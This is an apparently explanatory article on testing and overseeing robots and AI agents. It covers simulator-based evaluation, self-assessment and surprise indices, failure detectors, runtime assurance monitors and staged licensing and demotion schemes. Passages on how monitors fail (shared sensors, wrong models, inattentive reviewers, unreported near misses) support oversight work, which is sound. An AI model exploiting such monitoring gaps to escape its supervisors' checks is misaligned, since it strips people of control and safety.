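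A newer approach uses a video model to simulate what the robot's cameras would see after each movement. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics team, 2025) compares one such simulator with more than 1,600 real trials, covering eight versions of a policy and five tasks. The simulator predicted the versions' relative performance.

This makes a simulator useful for choosing between versions, but less useful for deciding whether the best one is good enough. If three policies succeed 30%, 40% and 50% of the time in simulation and 60%, 70% and 80% of the time in reality, the correlation is perfect but every prediction is 30 percentage points too low. A simulator could just as easily overestimate success, which is more dangerous. Before testers use simulated scores to decide whether a policy passes, they need to measure the size of the error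 with real trials of similar tasks, and run new trials when the tasks change.

### 61 of 100 and 96%

General-purpose language models can now also control robots. In "Can language models drive a humanoid robot?" (November 2026), Artificial Analysis tested several of them on ten tasks using a simulated humanoid. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes.

If the episodes were independent, the 95% interval for its success rate would be about 51% to 70%. That is too narrow if episodes of the same task resemble each other, because a model that can open one door will probably open the next. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of episodes by

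1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of episodes per task and ρ measures their similarity, from 0 for unrelated episodes to 1 for identical ones. With ten episodes per task and ρ = 0.3, the divisor is 3.7. The 100 episodes then reveal as much about the model's ability at other tasks of this kind as 27 independent ones would, and the interval widens to between 42% and 77%. More tasks would narrow it much faster than more repetitions of the same ten.

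"Gemini Robotics 2.5" (Google DeepMind, November 2026) reports a much higher figure, 96% success, for a real humanoid that used the company's models to pick and pack car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines. The two results do not show that one system is better than the other, because the factory robot did one kind of work in a place chosen for it, while GPT-6.2 Astra had to do ten different tasks with a simulated body. The strength of the factory evidence also depends on the number of attempts. The 95% interval would be 87% to 99% for 48 successes in 50 attempts, and 95% to 97% for 960 in 1,000.

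At a 96% success rate, one attempt in 25 fails. That rate counts a part left in its bin, which a worker can pack by hand, the same as a part dropped on the worker's foot. A factory that wants to let the robot work beside people therefore needs a separate count of failures that could hurt someone.

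## Self-assessment and monitoring during operation

A robot that drops one car part in 25 would be much easier to work beside if it stopped just before each drop. Examinations cannot warn of each failure, because they end before the work begins, and afterwards floors get wet, wheels wear down and people move the furniture. Engineers have therefore given robots ways to estimate their chances of success while they work, and have added separate monitors that can stop a robot or take control from it. A warning from either is usually worth acting on, but a robot's confidence is weaker evidence because it often comes from the same environment model that would cause the failure.

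*A Survey of Algorithmic Methods for Competency Self-Assessments in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2024) sorts self-assessment methods into test-based, learning-based and knowledge-based. For the ramp robot, a test-based method might check wheel slip against a limit set by its designer. A learning-based method would predict success from a record of earlier crossings and slides. A knowledge-based method would predict the next crossing's likely outcome from what the robot already uses to plan, such as its environment model. Many systems mix these approaches.

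### Event-triggered outcome assessment

The same three researchers combined a quick check of the environment model with a slower estimate of success in *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*. Their robot's environment model is a detailed simulator, and the method has four steps:

1. Before it sets off, the robot simulates the task ten times. It stores the positions it expects at each moment and calculates a confidence score from the simulated outcomes.
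2. As it drives, it compares its observed position with the stored prediction every second and calculates a surprise index.
3. If the index falls below a threshold δ, the robot simulates the rest of the task again from where it is now, including any obstacles it has detected since the start.
4. It stores the new predictions and reports a new confidence score to a supervisor, who decides whether to take over.

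The surprise index is the total probability of all observations less likely than the one the robot made. It runs from 0 for the most surprising observations to 1 for the least. If the prediction is a normal distribution with mean μ and the robot observes o, then

SI = P(|X − μ| > |o − μ|)

where X is a random draw from the prediction. Suppose the ramp robot expects to be 5 metres along its path after ten seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. At 4.5 metres the index is 0.32, and at 4 metres it is 0.046. With δ = 0.05, only the position at 4 metres makes the robot reconsider. When the robot tracks several quantities, the lowest index counts.

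The confidence score weighs good outcomes against bad ones. Each outcome has a value z, which is higher for better outcomes, and the user sets the lowest acceptable value z*. Then

U = Σ (z − z* + 1) P(z), over outcomes with z ≥ z*

L = Σ (z* − z) P(z), over outcomes with z < z*

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/L))

The printed formula cannot be exactly what the researchers used. U and L are never negative, so the score could not fall below 0.5, yet the robot reported scores close to zero. Israelsen and Ahmed (2022) mention in *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* that an earlier version also scales and shifts the result. Taking the logarithm of U/L first would give the full range from 0 to 1 and simplify the score to U/(U + L).

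Suppose the ramp robot has ten minutes to deliver a parcel, and z is the number of minutes it has to spare. In eight simulated runs it arrives after one minute, and in two it slides and arrives after thirty. U is 0.8 × 9 = 7.2, L is 0.2 × 20 = 4, and the simplified score is 0.64, which is "good confidence" on the researchers' scale. If the porter needed an hour instead of half an hour to fetch the robot, the score would drop to 0.42, or "fair confidence", although the robot would still succeed four times in five. The score is therefore not a probability of success and should not be compared directly with a required success rate.

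The researchers tested the surprise index with a small wheeled robot in a space of 4 by 10 metres. They ran 20 trials in each of three conditions, in simulation and with a real robot:

| Condition | Mean index in simulation | Mean index on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Rough ground that the model included | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Rough ground missing from the model | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| A blocked path missing from the model | 0.08 | 0.26 |

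The index clearly separated the conditions, though less sharply on the real robot, which drove over sandbags and encountered a cardboard box. The high values for the accurate model suggest that it predicted too wide a spread of positions. If the predicted spread had matched the real one, each index would have averaged 0.5, and the lowest of several would have averaged less. Predicting too wide a spread makes false alarms rare but also hides small deviations.

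In further simulations, the researchers tried seven thresholds from 0 to 1. Higher thresholds made the robot reassess more often, which kept its score closer to what constant reassessment would have produced but took more computing time. Checking for surprise took 0.003 seconds on average, while a reassessment took 46 seconds, which is acceptable when the robot encounters a box but too long when it encounters a pedestrian. *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* suggests a high threshold for a rover on Mars, which should notice trouble early, and a low one for a food delivery robot in San Francisco, which would otherwise keep stopping.

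The researchers also ran ten demonstrations with δ = 0.05 in which a box suddenly blocked the real robot's path. The robot stopped, reassessed and reported "very bad confidence". The supervisor steered it around the box. It then reported "very good confidence" and finished alone. The supervisor was the paper's first author, so the demonstrations do not show how well other people would use the reports. Conlon, Acharya and colleagues (2025) applied the same kind of score to an uncrewed aircraft's simulated surveillance mission in *Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system*. They found that the score captured changes in the aircraft's ability to meet its goals.

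### Five sources of doubt

Outcome assessment is one part of a larger framework called factorized machine self-confidence. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes this framework in most detail. The framework divides a robot's confidence into five factors: whether it understood the instruction, whether its model matches reality, whether its planning software finds good plans, how the plan is likely to turn out, and how it has done on similar tasks. With separate scores, a supervisor can see what kind of help the robot needs, for example that it misunderstood its instructions and a better map won't help.

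Confidence reports can improve people's decisions. Israelsen and Ahmed describe an experiment in which 255 people each made 40 decisions about whether to send an autonomous truck on a simulated delivery. People who saw scores for the likely outcome, the quality of the planning software or both did considerably better than people who saw neither. They also trusted the truck slightly more, and took about as long to decide. But the researchers had developed both scores assuming that the truck's model was correct, so the experiment did not test what happens when the scores are high but wrong.

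Assumption-alignment tracking relies less on a single model. In *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*, Cao, Gautam and colleagues had designers list the assumptions behind a robot's software and write a small check for each one. For a robot arm that arranges nine blocks on a table, these assumptions include normal lighting, a view of all nine blocks and a working gripper. The robot finds moments in earlier runs with a similar pattern of violated assumptions and uses those runs to predict how long the task will take.

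In four simulated mazes, the number of violations per unit of time correlated with the time a robot needed, with coefficients between 0.78 and 0.89. The checks also helped separate successes from failures earlier than measures of progress did, because a robot can detect a bad camera image before the image causes a mistake. However, when the researchers damaged a simulated robot's wheel more severely than in any earlier run, the robot was slow to correct its predictions.

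### Confidence from a wrong model

An agent with an inaccurate model may be confident in a wrong assessment of its own competence. *Robotic Self-Assessment of Competence* raises this problem for deep learning models, which are often overconfident in unfamiliar places.

This can be a serious problem for the ramp robot, whose model has no wet ramp. Before a crossing, all ten of its simulated runs succeed, so it reports full confidence. When it slides on a wet day, the surprise index falls almost to zero, and the robot reassesses by simulating ten more crossings of a dry ramp and reports full confidence again. The real robot in the experiments avoided this problem because its camera read tags on the obstacles and added them to the simulator. The researchers acknowledge that the method depends on a robot detecting and understanding obstacles. Some sensors, for instance, may not distinguish a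 concrete block from a cardboard box of the same size.

A simple improvement is to let surprise limit the robot directly, so that after an unexplained slide it would stop and call someone, whatever its new score. This prevents a second slide but not the first. It also means more calls for harmless oddities, because it is generally hard to tell a rare event that the model allows for from one it cannot explain, as *Using Surprise Index for Competency Assessment in Autonomous Decision-Making* (2023) points out. *Robotic Self-Assessment of Competence* proposes asking a person whenever the surroundings look unfamiliar, but that would not help here either, because this robot cannot sense that the ramp is wet.

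The other check is to compare the robot's predictions with a record that someone else keeps. Suppose the robot predicts a 95% chance of success on each crossing, but its true rate is 80%. Over 50 crossings, the porter will rescue it about ten times. If the prediction were right, ten or more rescues would happen in fewer than one in 5,000 such periods, so the manager can safely conclude that the robot is overconfident. The check works well for common failures, but for a collision that happens once in a thousand crossings, it takes thousands of crossings. Until then, the robot's own estimate adds very little to the evidence that the collision risk is low.

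### Learning how much autonomy to use

Competence-aware systems judge their competence from a supervisor's reactions instead of a simulator. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* describes four levels of autonomy, in which a person carries out the action, approves it in advance, watches and can override it, or leaves the robot alone. The robot records approvals, refusals and overrides, and learns how likely each one is in each situation. It then plans how to finish the task with the least total effort, including the supervisor's time. If the supervisor often refuses to let it use one crossing, the robot may learn to take a longer route. It must ask permission before trying a level outside its current limits.

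In the simulated campus, the robot initially asked for approval for 46% of its actions. By the 150th run of the same delivery, it did 87.5% of them alone, left the rest to a person and no longer asked for approval. With random deliveries across the campus, it needed about 450 runs and 375 responses from the supervisor to choose the best level of autonomy almost everywhere. A simulated car learned to pass obstacles in its lane from fewer than 60 responses, but had not learned the best level in about 10% of situations, which it had met rarely or never. Unusual situations are often the dangerous ones, so an average of 90% may overstate how safe the car is.

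The robot in these experiments learns what its supervisor will allow, which may differ from what is safe. The paper defines competence as the most cost-effective level of autonomy given how the supervisor responds, and accepts that a system is only as competent, in this sense, as its supervisor believes. If the campus manager becomes inattentive and approves every ramp crossing, the robot will learn to cross alone.

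Supervisor responses that seem random to a robot can also reveal a gap in its model. In *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy*, a robot counts the vehicles near a crosswalk, while its supervisor also considers visibility. The supervisor approves some crossings and refuses others, though the robot sees no difference between them. The robot then searches its unused sensor data for a feature that explains the difference and adds it to its model. This method could solve the wet-ramp problem if one of the robot's sensors registers moisture.

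In *Shared Autonomy Systems with Stochastic Operator Models* (2022), Costen, Rigter and colleagues objected that the method assumes a perfect human driver, and therefore that handing over control is always safe. In their example, a drone has a 60% chance of taking a good photograph by itself, compared with 90% with an alert operator and 30% with a tired one. Asking a tired operator for help therefore halves the chance of success. Their system estimates tiredness, which it cannot observe, from how well the operator has been doing.

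Two of the original researchers and a new co-author replied the next year in *Semi-Autonomous Systems with Contextual Competence Awareness* (Mahmud, Basich and Zilberstein, 2023). They accepted that the earlier system assumed a single operator who was perfectly consistent and never performed badly. This slightly overstates the assumption, since the 2020 paper allowed for a small rate of contradictory answers. Their new system has several operators, who may be tired, busy or on a poor connection. In a simulated drone mission with an operator who was sometimes busy, it learned the best level of autonomy in every situation, while the old system did so in 78% of them. When both systems already knew the best levels, the new one's cost of human help was about a sixth of the old one's.

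The reply fixes only part of the problem, because the new system must be told each operator's condition. Software can easily log whether someone is busy or has a bad connection, but not whether they are tired or bored. Costen, Gautier and colleagues have since studied several robots that share one fallible operator, whose attention and skill are hidden from the robots, in *Multi-Robot Allocation of Assistance from a Shared Uncertain Operator*.

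### Asking for help at a chosen error rate

A robot should ask for help often enough to be safe, but not so often that it is useless. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit et al., 2023) introduced KnowNo, a method for deciding when a robot that plans with a language model should ask. In the paper's example, a robot is told to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. The language model lists possible next steps and gives each a confidence between 0 and 1. These numbers are often too high, so KnowNo uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns unreliable confidences into sets of options with a known error rate.

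The developers first collect N example scenarios with known correct answers. For each one they calculate 1 minus the confidence that the model gave the correct answer. They sort these scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position

⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

where ε is the error rate they will accept and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 scenarios and ε = 0.1, this is the 90th score. If it is 0.7, the robot keeps every option with a confidence of at least 0.3. When the plastic bowl gets 0.5 and the metal one 0.4, it keeps both and asks. When the plastic bowl gets 0.8 and no other option reaches 0.3, it acts alone.

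The set then contains the correct option in at least 90% of new scenarios on average, however poor the model's confidences are, though a model with poor confidences asks for help more often. Ren and colleagues used 400 example scenarios and a slightly stricter threshold so that the guarantee would hold with 99% probability for the particular examples they had collected. KnowNo needed 10% to 24% less human help than the methods they compared it with.

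The guarantee holds only if new scenarios come from the same distribution as the examples and the person answers correctly. It also limits the average error rate over all scenarios, including those in which the robot asks. If the robot asks in half of them and always gets the right answer, it can be wrong in 20% of the others and still meet a 10% limit. Someone deciding whether to leave the robot unsupervised needs the error rate for the scenarios in which it does not ask, which the guarantee does not give.

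### Failure detectors for robot policies

KnowNo evaluates a plan before the robot moves. Newer detectors monitor a neural network while it controls the robot. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, trained a detector only on successful runs. It raises an alarm when the robot's observations and movements differ too much from those in the training runs. This method requires no failure data, but it can also raise an alarm in unfamiliar situations that are not dangerous. Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *SAFE*, trained a detector on the internal activations of vision-language-action models during both successes and failures. It could also detect failures at tasks that were not in its training data. Both detectors use conformal prediction to set the alarm threshold.

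The usefulness of such an alarm depends on how often the robot fails. Suppose a detector catches 90% of failures and raises a false alarm in 5% of successful attempts. A robot that succeeds 96% of the time fails 40 times in 1,000 attempts. The detector catches 36 of these failures, misses four, and raises 48 false alarms, so more than half of its alarms are false. As the robot improves, the share of false alarms rises, and workers may start to ignore them. An alarm also has to come early enough. Many statistics count an alarm as a detection even if it sounds when a part has already left the gripper, which is too late to protect a worker's foot.

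### Runtime assurance

Runtime assurance can keep a machine safe without anyone having to predict whether its main controller will fail. The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). The main controller is untrusted and may be a neural network. A monitor checks the machine's state many times a second, and a switching rule gives control to a simple, verified backup controller while the backup can still keep the machine safe.

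Take a shuttle driving at 10 metres per second towards a parked lorry. The backup does nothing but brake, at 5 metres per second squared. Up to half a second can pass between the last check that the shuttle passed and the moment the brakes take hold. In that time the main controller might do the worst possible thing and accelerate at 2 metres per second squared. The monitor therefore requires a clear distance of at least

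d = vt + ½at² + (v + at)² / 2b + m

where v is the speed, t the delay, a the worst acceleration, b the braking rate and m a safety margin of 1 metre. The shuttle covers 5.25 metres during the delay and reaches 11 metres per second, then needs 12.1 metres to stop. With the margin, the limit is 18.35 metres. At 20 metres from the lorry the main controller may still do as it likes, but at 18 metres the backup brakes.

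Engineers can therefore let an unproven controller drive the shuttle if they prove that the backup can stop the shuttle from every state the monitor permits, whatever the main controller does during the delay. They can prove this because it involves only a few lines of arithmetic and a brake. No one can prove as much about a large neural network. Some aircraft already use runtime assurance. The proof covers only the stated danger, though, not whether the shuttle will reach its destination. A bad main controller could trigger the brakes at every corner, so an operator should treat frequent switching as evidence against that controller.

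The proof also depends on the numbers in the rule. On a wet road, the brakes might slow the shuttle by only 2.5 metres per second squared, and it would need 30.45 metres to stop. If the monitor still uses the figure for a dry road, the backup could start too late and the shuttle could hit the lorry at about 7.4 metres per second, or 27 kilometres per hour. The monitor's environment model would then be wrong in the same way as the overconfident ramp robot's. Engineers can avoid this by always assuming the worst road conditions, but the shuttle would be slower.

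Shared sensors are a more common weakness. Suppose the main controller's camera misses one pedestrian in 1,000, and a separate radar for the monitor misses one in 100. If the misses are independent, both systems miss one pedestrian in 100,000. If the monitor uses the same camera, both miss the same one in 1,000, and the backup doesn't start in those cases. Real separate sensors fall in between, since heavy rain can affect both. Sensor range also limits speed. If the sensors detect obstacles only 15 metres ahead, the monitor has to hold the shuttle to about 8.7 metres per second even on an empty road.

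Sometimes there is no safe backup. Braking works when a parked lorry blocks the road, but stopping on a railway crossing puts a shuttle in more danger, and a robot already sliding down a wet ramp cannot stop at all. In such cases the monitor has to act earlier, while a safe choice remains, by keeping the shuttle off the crossing until there is room on the far side, or the robot off the ramp until someone has checked that it is dry.

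## Proposals to license agents in stages

Even if a monitor keeps a robot off wet ramps, someone still has to decide whether the robot may cross dry ones alone. Philosophers, engineers and defence analysts have proposed licensing schemes for such decisions. They agree that authority should grow in steps and depend on evidence, but differ over who should grant it, how much evidence is enough, and whether evidence from one setting counts in another. Some road authorities already issue permits in stages, but the licensing schemes remain proposals.

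### Licences for military systems

Tate, Grier and colleagues at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) designed a licensing scheme for the US military in *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* (2016). They intended it as an alternative to exhaustive testing, which is impossible for a machine that keeps learning. The licence permits a system to carry out certain missions in certain environments, much as a driver's licence may cover cars but not buses.

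The applicant supports the licence with "dependability cases", which extend the safety case to matters such as security and effectiveness. In one such case, the applicant might claim that the ramp robot does not slide on dry days. The evidence could include a mathematical proof about the robot's speed controller, 200 test crossings and the record of a similar robot elsewhere.

Testers score behaviour with what the paper calls a normative oracle, which consists of a standard of good behaviour, a way to compare the machine with it, and a score. The oracle doesn't need to identify the best action. For example, planning a route over rough ground is hard, but anyone can see that getting stuck is bad. If developers later build such a check into the machine, they need a new outside check on it. Tate and colleagues cite the Boeing 787, whose software had a routine for handling misaligned packets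 of transponder data. Nobody monitored that routine during testing, so the developers did not know how often the fault occurred or how long recovery took.

The paper's example of staging is a reconnaissance drone that has trouble with wind. Its first licence covers light winds over flat ground. Later licences add either stronger winds or obstacles, and only the last covers both. This order makes sense because a gust that pushes a drone two metres off course is harmless over a field but dangerous beside a power line, a risk that separate tests of wind and obstacles would miss.

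A licence's scope can also shrink. Learning systems need retesting at intervals or after particular events, and if they perform worse, the operator may be able to restore the original software. A monitor that detects growing differences between the machine's decisions and the standard can trigger a recall. The paper does not specify how much evidence is enough or which body would issue the licences. IDA later noted that some defence safety organisations already work much like certifiers, though without close ties to development and other testing. The US Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends iterative testing and ongoing validation, two of the scheme's main ideas.

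### Approval modelled on drug trials

David Danks and Alex John London, then both at Carnegie Mellon University, proposed in 2017 that governments approve self-driving cars in phases, as they do drugs. According to Rea's *AI Ethics Experts Propose Driverless Car Regulations Similar To Drug Approval Process*, cars would start in simulation, the equivalent of pre-clinical trials, and then move to a few real places with trained human "co-pilots". Regulators would next issue permits with monitoring, and ease the restrictions as the cars met their goals.

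London and Danks (2018) explain in *Regulating Autonomous Vehicles* why ordinary vehicle standards are a poor fit for automated cars. A braking standard assumes known conditions, and with cruise control the driver judges whether the road is suitable. An automated car has to recognise the conditions itself. The regulator should therefore approve an "ensemble" of the hardware, the software and the conditions the car is expected to recognise and handle. A delivery lorry that runs between fixed depots becomes a different ensemble if it starts delivering to any address in the city, and needs a new evaluation even if its code is unchanged.

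One proposal is to regulate self-driving cars through an agency with powers like those of the US Food and Drug Administration. The agency could keep cars off the market, compel companies to disclose all their design and test data, monitor approved cars and order changes. It would limit each approval to the conditions in which the car had met the required standard.

London and Danks consider a claim of two million miles without an accident relatively uninformative because it omits where the car drove. This is a little harsh, since by the rule of three such a record puts the 95% upper limit on the accident rate at 1.5 per million miles, though only for the same mix of roads and weather.

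The comparison with medicine is weakest on consent, because pedestrians near a test car have not agreed to take part in the trial, as patients in a drug trial have. London and Danks accept that this concern is legitimate, but reply that some learning has to happen on real roads and that a regulator who can halt the trial is better than none. This is a good argument for having the regulator, but the pedestrians still have not consented.

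### Dynamic certification

*Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* (Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues, including Danks, 2022) developed the idea further. It treats certification as a list of permitted uses and contexts that regulators and designers keep revising. Early tests take place in a laboratory, transitional tests in real settings under close control, and confirmatory tests in monitored use. A system can also return to an earlier stage. During transitional tests, engineers put the machine in difficult conditions to find its limits. Confirmatory tests are also used to find cases in which the machine works as designed but its users wanted something else.

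Their worked example is a delivery drone that must land wherever it is when it loses its wireless connection. The drone must not land on a robot that is moving on the ground below. The designers describe the problem with two probabilities: p₁, that the drone loses its connection, and p₂, that a grounded drone regains it. They then compute the best flight plan and its chance of a delivery without a collision. If they assume that p₁ equals p₂, the chance is never below about 93%. If field tests show that the two differ, they compute it again.

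The certificate might then allow flights only where p₁ is at most 0.15. A suburb could meet this limit while a city centre, where concrete weakens the signal, does not. The designers could fit a better radio, ask for more signal towers, or have the drone land only on roofs. Landing on roofs removes the danger to the ground robot whatever the two probabilities are, but the drone may wait there for a very long time. A real regulator would hardly accept a success rate of 93%, so the example only illustrates the method.

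*Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes the process as one that "terminates yet starts again", because the surroundings keep changing. *Navigating the sociotechnical labyrinth* (2024) applies it to AI in physical machines, with real-time monitoring. A drawback of this flexibility is that a manufacturer may never know for certain what it has to prove.

### Certificates from independent bodies

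Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, define certification more strictly, as an independent body's decision that a system complies with regulations. They call this a legal assessment, not a scientific one. Certification depends on written standards. They found that most existing standards contain little or nothing on autonomy or uncertainty, so a robot could comply with every standard without anyone having examined its decisions. They propose describing autonomous systems in three layers and working out how to certify each.

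They also argue that a certifier sometimes has to know why a machine acted. One car may break the speed limit because it has stored the wrong limit, and another because speeding up is the only way to avoid a crash. A scheme that demotes machines by counting violations would treat the two alike, though only the first car has a faulty environment model.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes certificates that set the highest level of autonomy at which a software agent may work. The levels are defined by the user's role, from an operator who directs the work to an observer who can only switch the agent off. A developer submits a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", an argument that the agent behaves at the stated level and no higher. A government institute, non-profit organisation or company then runs private tests and issues the certificate. The certificate lapses if the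 developer changes the agent or its environment, though renewal can be quick after a minor change. A delivery robot would presumably need its certificate renewed after getting a new arm or moving to another campus.

Such a certificate is no evidence of competence, because a robot that asks permission before every crossing could earn one and still slide. The suggested test also fits the proposal awkwardly, because its result depends heavily on the agent's ability, which the paper elsewhere separates from autonomy. Testers add human help step by step until the agent reaches a required success rate, then assign a level based on the help it needed.

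### Autonomous Robotics Compliance

The most detailed scheme for robots is also one of the newest. Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC*, a proposal from the company Wybe Labs, divide the decision into three layers. A laboratory tests the robot's AI model on physical safety, an independent body assesses the complete robot, and the site's operator and a named responsible person authorise the work. An authorisation, or grant, covers one robot, one kind of task and one site. It has five dimensions:

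| Dimension | Range | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A0 (remote control) to A5 (no supervision or limits) | No route to A5 exists yet |
| Human contact | C0 (none) to C3 (clinical care) | Physical assistance is limited to A2 with live supervision, and clinical care to A1 |
| Environment | E0 (industrial site), E1 (institution such as a care home), E2 (private home) | Evidence does not carry over to a higher class |
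| Learning | LM0 (frozen software) to LM3 (learning across a fleet) | Learning on site is limited to A3, and fleet learning usually to A2 |
| Status | Provisional, earned, suspended or revoked | Earned status lasts only while the robot meets its conditions |

Under the environment rule, a robot's 10,000 faultless hours in a warehouse do not count towards a grant in a care home, nor does a good record in a care home count towards work in someone's kitchen. The learning limits exist because a robot that learns on site may, after a month, differ from the one the assessors examined.

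Eide and Holt illustrate the scheme with a robot that delivers meals in a care home. In their hypothetical assessment, it averages 857 points but scores 720 on coping with unfamiliar situations, below the minimum of 750, so the assessors give it only conditional approval. It starts at A2, under supervision. To earn A3, it needs at least 400 supervised hours at that site, no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, correct handling of at least 98% of exceptions, and no unresolved near misses or more serious incidents. Correct handling means that the robot secures whatever it is holding, announces its status, withdraws to a safe position, calls the responsible person and waits.

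The limit of 0.25 interventions per 100 hours allows one intervention in 400 hours. A robot that needs help at exactly that rate has a 74% chance of passing. The chance is 41% for a robot that needs help twice as often and 9% for one that needs it four times as often. Even with no interventions in 400 hours, the 95% upper confidence bound would be 0.75 per 100 hours, three times the permitted rate. Showing with the same confidence that a robot meets the limit would take 1,200 hours without an intervention. The evidence on injuries is weaker still, since 400 hours without one rules out only rates above about one per 133 hours.

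Eide and Holt acknowledge that their proposed thresholds lack empirical validation. The requirement for new hours at every site may be stricter than necessary. A chain of 20 care homes would have to supervise the same model of robot for 8,000 hours in total, although experience in the first 19 homes is surely some evidence about the twentieth. The scheme is more lenient about who decides, because it lets the operator sign the grant even though the operator often saves money when the robot needs less supervision.

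### The Digital Apprentice and continuous authorization

*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) presents a promotion rule for software agents that assist professionals. An agent holds a separate level of authority for each skill. It starts by observing, then produces drafts that a person reviews in full, then proposes outputs that take effect once a person approves them, and finally works alone under monitoring.

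The evidence is the correction rate ρ, the share of outputs that a person had to correct in a block of fixed size. The agent qualifies for promotion if

ρ(now) < ρ(three blocks earlier) and ρ(now) ≤ τ

where τ is a chosen limit. If a validated quality score exists, enough of the outputs must also reach an acceptable score. A person then has to approve the promotion. Suppose that an agent needs 10, 7, 5 and 3 corrections in successive blocks of 50 outputs, and that τ is 8%. Its rate has fallen from 20% to 6%, so it meets both conditions. Demotion requires no approval. The system takes a level away whenever the correction rate or the agent's uncertainty about unfamiliar inputs exceeds a set limit, and regaining the level requires new evidence and a new approval.

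Because the formula requires the correction rate to fall, an agent that never needed a correction could not be promoted after its first review stage. An exception for agents already well below τ would solve this.

A more serious problem, which Weber and Taneja acknowledge, is that the rate also falls when reviewers stop paying attention. They recommend occasionally inserting known errors to see whether the reviewer notices. For the ramp robot, a tester could stage an unsafe approach and see whether the attendant presses the stop button. Weber and Taneja's pilot, which used an AI judge to measure output quality on 40 to 60 prompts per condition, did not test whether the promotion rule selects reliable agents.

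In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, Shajari (2026) distinguishes evidence that is wrong from evidence that no longer applies. A trading program's test results from calm markets are still accurate during a crash, but they do not justify its authority then. Under Shajari's system, the program's authority therefore shrinks when markets become volatile and can recover when the evidence applies again, up to a limit set by its owner. Shajari tested the software only in simulated trading.

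### Who grants authority and what ends it

| Proposal | Who grants authority | Evidence | How long it lasts | What ends or reduces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tate and colleagues | A controlling authority, not specified | Dependability cases | Until the next retest or major change | Worse results or a recall |
| London and Danks | A new national regulator | Staged trials and data from use | As long as monitoring supports it | An order from the regulator |
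| Bakirtzis and colleagues | Regulators, working with designers | Mathematical models and tests | Until the next revision | Evidence that a context is too risky |
| *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* | An independent third party | An autonomy case and private tests | While agent and environment stay the same | A change to either |
| Eide and Holt | The site's operator and a named person | Independent assessment and supervised hours | While the robot meets its conditions | Poor figures or an incident, automatically |
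| Weber and Taneja | The person who directs the agent | Correction rates and quality scores | While monitoring finds no decline | Too many corrections or too much uncertainty, automatically |

None of these proposals relies on a fixed expiry date. They end an agent's authority when a particular event occurs, which works only if someone detects the event. If a care home stops logging interventions, for example, its robot's record will look excellent however often staff have to step in. An expiry date would be a crude but useful backstop, because the operator would have to produce new evidence to renew the agent's authority.

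### Fifty-nine successes in a row

A strict promotion rule can still let some poor robots through, and it can also reject many good ones. Suppose the campus manager promotes a robot after 59 successful crossings in a row, a number that comes from the same reasoning as the rule of three. A robot that succeeds on 95% of crossings has a chance of 0.95⁵⁹, or about 5%, of passing. One that succeeds on 99% has a chance of 0.99⁵⁹, or about 55%, so the rule rejects almost half of these robots.

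Many makers of good robots will naturally ask for another try. If the manager allows ten tries, the 95% robot's chance of passing at least once is

1 − (1 − 0.0485)¹⁰ ≈ 0.39

Suppose half of all candidate robots are 95% reliable and half are 99% reliable. The less reliable robots make up about 8% of those that pass if each robot can take the test only once, but 28% if each can take it up to ten times.

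A rule that lets a robot start again after each failure, with no limit, tests only how long its operator is willing to keep trying, because every robot eventually passes. A robot that succeeds on 95% of crossings needs an average of 392 crossings to complete 59 in a row, which takes about 39 days at ten a day.

The manager can allow for retries by raising the threshold. With ten tries and a requirement of 103 successes in a row, the 95% robot again has a 5% chance of ever passing, while the 99% robot has a 99% chance. This can take up to 1,030 crossings. A shorter option is a single trial of 124 crossings with two failures allowed, which the 95% robot passes 5% of the time and the 99% robot 87% of the time. This suits a slide that takes up half an hour of a porter's time, but nobody should allow two failures when a failure means hitting a pedestrian.

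Makers usually change something before they try again, and a repaired robot should get a new trial. But if the repair does nothing, the new trial only gives the robot another chance to pass by luck. The manager should therefore ask the makers to explain what they changed and why it should help.

### Why demotion should be easier than promotion

ARC and the Digital Apprentice both make authority slow to gain and quick to lose. One reason is that a robot may injure someone if the manager wrongly promotes it, whereas a wrong demotion only means that an attendant has to walk beside it for a few weeks.

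Failures also provide more information than successes. A success is only about 1.04 times (0.99/0.95) as likely from the 99% robot as from the 95% robot, while a failure is five times as likely from the 95% robot. One failure therefore offsets the evidence from about 39 successes. Speed also matters, because the robot can make 70 crossings in the week a committee may need to meet.

An oversensitive trigger demotes reliable robots too often. Suppose that any slide demotes the robot and that 59 successes in a row restore it. The 99% robot slides once in 100 crossings on average, then needs about 81 supervised crossings to regain its position. It would spend 45% of its crossings under supervision, although nothing is wrong with it. Weber and Taneja therefore base demotion on an error rate instead of single errors. If the manager demotes a robot after three or more slides in a block of 50 crossings,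 the 99% robot loses its position in 1.4% of blocks and the 95% robot in 46%.

Demotion can also depend on how severe a failure is. In ARC, the operator only logs a minor deviation, but a near miss suspends the grant and an injury that needs treatment revokes it. This gives staff who depend on the robot a reason not to report near misses, so automatic demotion needs a source of reports that the operator does not control. Demotion must also leave the machine in a safe state. A drone that loses its permission in mid-air still has to land, and control should not pass suddenly to a person who is not ready for it.

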